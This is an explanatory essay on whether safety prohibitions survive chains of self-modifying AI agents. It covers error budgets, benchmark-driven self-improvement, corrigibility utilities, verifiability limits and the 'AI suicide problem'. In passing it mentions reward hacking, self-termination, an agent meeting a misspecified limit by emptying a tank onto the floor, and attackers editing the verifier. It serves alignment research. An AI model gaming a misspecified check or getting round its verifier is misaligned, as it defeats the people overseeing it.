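If one agent in the chain approves an unchecked successor, the induction no longer protects later generations, because an unchecked agent may install any agent. The proof for the tank avoids this by assuming that every check is correct and that the model matches the real tank. Designers of real systems may have to rely on weaker assumptions.

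### Small errors in a long chain

Suppose each generation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of approving a bad successor, independently of the others. The chance that 10,000 generations all choose correctly is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A boiler controller that replaces itself every second would get through 10,000 generations in under three hours.

The risk of error adds up over the generations when each one makes a new, independent judgement, for example by testing a new design. If every agent contains the same checking routine V, the designers take the risk of a bug in V only once.

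Designers can limit the total risk by making each check stricter than the last. If the first check errs with probability at most δ/2, the second at most δ/4, the third at most δ/8, and so on, these bounds sum to δ. The probability that at least one check errs is no more than that sum, so even an infinite chain fails with probability at most δ, whether or not the errors are independent.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with error budgets of this kind. The system compares a proposed version with the current one on fresh test cases, and adopts the proposed version only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. The paper proves that if the budgets add up to at most δ, the chance of ever adopting a version that is no better than the one it replaces is also at most δ.

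Stricter checks require more evidence. Let μ be the true improvement in average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be the budget for one check. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues show that a good candidate passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of comparisons is more than

(2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

With δ = 5%, β = 10% and an improvement of one percentage point, the first check needs about 236,000 comparisons. If the budgets halve each time, the thousandth check needs about 15.6 million. Wu and colleagues suggest the budgets δ/(k(k + 1)) for k = 1, 2, 3, …, which also add up to δ but shrink more slowly. With these, the thousandth check needs about 631,000.

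If there is a limit on how strong the evidence from a single check can be, the expected number of changes the system ever adopts is finite. This is acceptable for a prohibition as long as the last version is safe to keep.

Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated chains of 40 rounds each on a numerical problem. In 76.5% of the chains, a quick screen with eight comparisons let in at least one change that was no better. The full method let in none but used about 8.9 times as many comparisons. A plain test with a 5% error rate for each change also let in none, so this experiment does not show that shrinking budgets were necessary.

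*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method that limits the expected share of bad changes among those a system accepts. When the system accepted every change that scored higher on validation tasks, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. The method reduced this to 2.78%. Such a limit is useful if an agent is supposed to perform well on average, but even one bad successor in a hundred can be too many if the agent has to pass on a prohibition.

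More basically, testing can measure how often something happens but cannot show that it never will. Suppose a new controller runs for three million simulated steps without an overflow. A controller that overflows once in a million steps would pass this test only about 5% of the time. But one that overflows once in two million steps would pass about 22% of the time, and at one step a second it would overflow after about 23 days on average. The designers' budget therefore has to cover the steps that approved agents take as well as the approvals. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not limit rare catastrophic losses.

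### Benchmarks instead of proofs

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes its own code without proofs. It starts with one coding agent built around a language model that stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own test results and edits its own code to make a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

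After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on the SWE-bench benchmark had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on the Polyglot benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive accepts agents that score lower than their parents. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops, and Zhang and colleagues consider accepting them a strength, because a poor agent may lead to a better one later. This works for improving a score, since the system can always return to an earlier agent, but it would not work for a prohibition, because returning to an earlier controller does not undo an overflow.

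Zhang and colleagues gave up proofs because in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. A new testing tool, for example, may help one agent and confuse another. But a prohibition requires only a proof that the change preserves the invariant, not that it is useful. A designer could therefore use a benchmark search as the suggester, to find promising changes, and still require a proof of safety before adopting one.

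In the experiments, safety depended on parts of the system that the agents could not change. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, and the procedure for managing the archive was fixed. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour but warn that if the benchmarks do not measure safety, self-modification could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

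The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists several successors, and *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later version in which the agents can also change the procedure that proposes changes. The more the agents can change, the more the prohibition depends on the sandbox, which has the same role as the overflow pipe that no agent could block.

### Safety goals that every successor inherits

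Instead of testing each successor, designers can give all of them the same safety goals and calculate how often imperfect agents will fail. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for agents that are supposed to let people correct them and shut them down. Each agent has five separate utilities:

1. deferring to a human;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
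4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task.

The agent adds these up with weights chosen so that success at the task cannot compensate for a safety failure. In each of T rounds, the agent can act, ask a human for approval and wait, or shut itself down. Its actions can include creating another agent. The agent fails if, in any round, it acts without approval, shuts itself down unasked, lies, or does something irreversible.

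Nayebi's theorem assumes that the agent discounts each later round by a factor γ below 1, and that every agent it creates inherits the five utilities. It allows two kinds of error. The learned utilities may be wrong by up to ε₁ in any round, and the agent's plan may fall short of the best plan by up to ε₂. Then

P(failure) ≤ (ε₂ + 4ε₁/(1 − γ)) · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹),

where C depends on how far the safety utilities outweigh the alternatives.

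The bound is zero if there are no errors. Otherwise, the last factor, which comes from discounting, makes it grow very quickly with the number of rounds. Discounting gives very little weight to a failure in a late round, so a plan can be almost optimal and still fail often in late rounds. The same effect made a discounting agent nearly indifferent to an overflow a minute away.

The theorem's other conditions make this worse. Let W be the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted task reward. The theorem requires certain safety margins to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). One of these margins is at most the smallest safety weight, which is less than W/4. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/4, and γ must therefore be below 1/9.

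For ten rounds, the last factor is then more than 400 million, so the bound is below 100% only if the other two factors multiply to less than about 2 in a billion. This doesn't mean that the agents will fail, since the theorem gives only an upper limit, but the theorem guarantees very little about a long chain. The theorem also assumes that successors inherit the safety goals, which V had to enforce in the tank.

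### Agents that trust each other's choices

Demski and colleagues study whether an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change itself. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent judges an action by how good a commitment to take it in the present situation would have seemed before the agent observed anything.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same outwardly without it. Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects utility, so the two policies have equal utility and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But an agent that has already chosen all its future responses violates the Vingean principle, because it knows in advance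 what its successor will do.

A second version chooses one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to choose red or green twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. An agent with this problem has a reason to modify itself, so Demski and colleagues assume the problem doesn't arise.

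Under this and several other assumptions, the second version provably does not strictly prefer to modify itself either. The parent has to know its successor's decision rule, but not which action the rule will select.

The parent must also value "my successor will take the best action" at least as highly as it would value the best action itself if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they concede that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. They also assume that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot cause another self-modification.

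This result is too weak to guarantee that a prohibition holds. An agent with no strict preference may still remove a safeguard if it expects to lose nothing by doing so. The theorem also applies to an agent whose utility function accepts a small chance of overflow in exchange for more water. So designers still have to put the prohibition into the utility function and make sure that the agent never regards breaking it as worthwhile.

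### Can an algorithm tell whether a successor is safe?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying system will remain safe. The argument uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do.

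Let Φ be a rule that turns each program into its successor, and suppose that if two programs compute the same function, so do their successors. A step preserves a program's safety status if the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Whether a step does this depends only on the function that the program computes. If some programs keep their status and others don't, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the step preserves its status.

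Gumbau Mezquita goes further and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program's successor will be safe, even if we know that the present program is safe. Only a system that has stopped changing what it computes could then have a lasting safety certificate.

The paper's own example shows that this conclusion does not follow. A program in the example counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. A safe program's successor gives an output only for the input 0, so it is always unsafe. An algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is therefore correct about the successor of every program we know to be safe. The hard part is finding out whether the first program is safe, and the conclusion assumes that we already know this.

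Suppose a controller adds no water itself but installs a successor that runs some program p and floods the tank if p ever stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can decide for every such successor whether it will flood the tank.

But a verifier can reject any successor that comes without a proof of safety, including some that are harmless, so it doesn't have to decide every case. V would reject all the controllers that wait for p, because they can open the valve without going through V.

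Gumbau Mezquita notes that Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, but argues that safety concerns what a program does. The proof for the tank connects the two by showing that every controller with V in the right place, which is a property of its text, keeps the level at 10 or below. The rest of the controller can change indefinitely, so the system can keep changing what it computes.

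The paper also concedes that its theorem may not apply if the system allows only a fixed set of changes, though it says this sacrifices self-improvement. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much an agent loses by restricting itself to successors it can analyse.

The loss is small for the tank, because a controller could contain a neural network that nobody understands as long as every command to the valve goes through V. The loss is much greater if no simple check on actions can detect the forbidden event. Suppose an agent gives advice and must never cause a serious accident. The safety of its advice depends on what people do with it, and there may be no practical way to prove that the advice is safe. The agent would then have to reject most of its own proposals.

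Another of Gumbau Mezquita's results is a stronger objection to testing. If a verifier accepts every program that behaves correctly on a finite set of test inputs, it will accept some program that behaves badly on other inputs. This applies to benchmarks like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but not to a verifier that reads the program's code.

Nayebi proves a similar undecidability result for arbitrary agents that an attacker has modified, and suggests checking only a limited number of steps. An agent could pass a 100-step check and still fail on step 101. The designers can prevent this by also requiring that the state after 100 steps satisfy the invariant I, so that the same argument covers the next 100 steps. The one-step obligation is this same check with a limit of one step.

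### When the model is wrong

V calculates with the level that the gauge shows. Suppose the tank holds 4 units and the gauge is stuck at 4. V approves adding 3 units, since 4 + 3 is at most 10, and then approves the same addition twice more because the gauge still reads 4. V's arithmetic is correct each time, but the tank now holds 13 units, which is over the limit.

The designers may also have described the forbidden event badly. Suppose they wanted to keep the floor dry but wrote only that the tank's level must never exceed 10. An agent that empties the tank onto the floor through a hose satisfies that condition. A better suggester can make this problem worse, because it searches for useful actions that pass the check, and some of those may pass only because the designers left something out.

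Wu and colleagues point out that accounting for an error budget cannot repair a misspecified objective. Nayebi's theorem allows for mistakes in the utilities, but only if the designers know how large those mistakes can be.

A safety margin helps with errors of limited size. If the gauge can be wrong by at most 1 unit, V can require x + a + 1 ≤ 10, where x is the reading and a is the amount to add. If an event is misdescribed, people need to be able to correct the description later. An agent that installs only successors with the original V will not make this correction, so the designers have to keep a way to change V from outside.

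Changes from outside the model can also break the chain. The preservation premise covers only the steps in the model, which in the tank example are the agents' own actions. It doesn't rule out an attacker editing V or a memory fault damaging it. Demski and colleagues leave such faults out of their theory by assuming that the hardware runs the software faithfully.

Designers can include some faults in the model. Suppose the machine stores three copies of V, compares them every second, and replaces any copy that differs from the other two. The condition "all three copies are intact after each repair" is then inductive if faults damage at most one copy per second and the repair mechanism works.

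If a fault damages a copy with probability 10⁻⁹ each second, a single copy has about a 3% chance of damage within a year. With three copies and independent faults, the chance that two of them fail in the same second at some point in the year is about 1 in 10 billion. But an attacker who can edit one copy can probably edit all three, so keeping three copies protects much better against accidents than against attacks.

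### Why a strict agent may shut itself down

Suppose a tank agent may take an action only if it can prove in T that the tank will never overflow afterwards. Its two options are to close the valve permanently and delete itself, or to add some water and leave a copy of itself in charge.

The first option needs only a short proof about the valve. For the second, the agent has to prove that whatever its copy does on the basis of a proof in T is safe, and the Löbian obstacle prevents this, so the agent's rule permits only deletion. *Vingean reflection* calls this the AI suicide problem and claims that most logical agents with a strong safety requirement have it. An agent can have this problem without any wish to die.

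Researchers had noticed similar behaviour before. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), a 2011 paper by Orseau and Ring analysed self-modifying agents and found both self-termination and reward hacking, in which an agent obtains reward without doing what its designers wanted.

Whether an agent has the problem depends on what it must prove in order to continue.

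| Design | Can it continue unchanged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Must prove in T that the tank will never overflow | No | It would have to trust its own proofs in T |
| Consistency waterfall | No, but it can continue with the next theory | Each theory proves only later ones consistent |
| Model polymorphism | Yes | Its trust needs to cover one replacement fewer at each step |
| Installs only agents that contain V | Yes | A copy visibly contains V |
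| Uses V to check the arithmetic | Yes | T proves that V's test is correct |
| Keeps its current code as its fallback | Yes | It needs no new proof to use the fallback |

For the last design in the table, the designers must prove in advance that the fallback is safe. Otherwise the agent continues without any guarantee.

An agent can have a related problem with its own notes. *Vingean reflection* describes an agent that runs out of memory and writes a theorem φ in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and concludes that it must once have proved φ. By the usual Löbian argument, it cannot in general conclude from this that φ is true, so it has to prove φ again.

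Nik Weaver suggested letting such an agent act on □φ, or on □□φ, as if it had proved φ. The agent can then use its notebook, but it still cannot trust a copy of itself, because it cannot tell from the copy's actions how many boxes the copy's proof had.

An agent can also have a reason to shut down even if it trusts itself completely. Suppose the valve has a one in a billion chance of sticking open each time an agent uses it. An agent that puts minimizing the chance of overflow above everything else will never open the valve. In the numerical experiment by Wu and colleagues, rejecting every change was perfectly safe in this sense, but the system solved 47.22% of its tasks, compared with 77.66% under the full method.

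The designers could instead cap the total risk. With a cap of 1 in 1,000, the agents could use the valve a million times before they had to stop. Because each use carries the same risk, they would eventually reach any cap unless a later generation fitted a better valve.

Nayebi's agents have a reason not to shut down unasked. Under their highest-weighted utility, this is as bad as acting without approval, and waiting for a human decision is better than either. This avoids the problem by letting a person decide which risks are worth taking.

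Shutting down may not be safe anyway. A boiler still needs a controller while its fire is burning. Even at the tank, the operators will probably replace a controller that deletes itself, and the replacement may be unchecked. An agent whose model includes the operators might therefore be unable to prove that deleting itself is safe. If it can't prove that anything else is safe either, it has to use its fallback.
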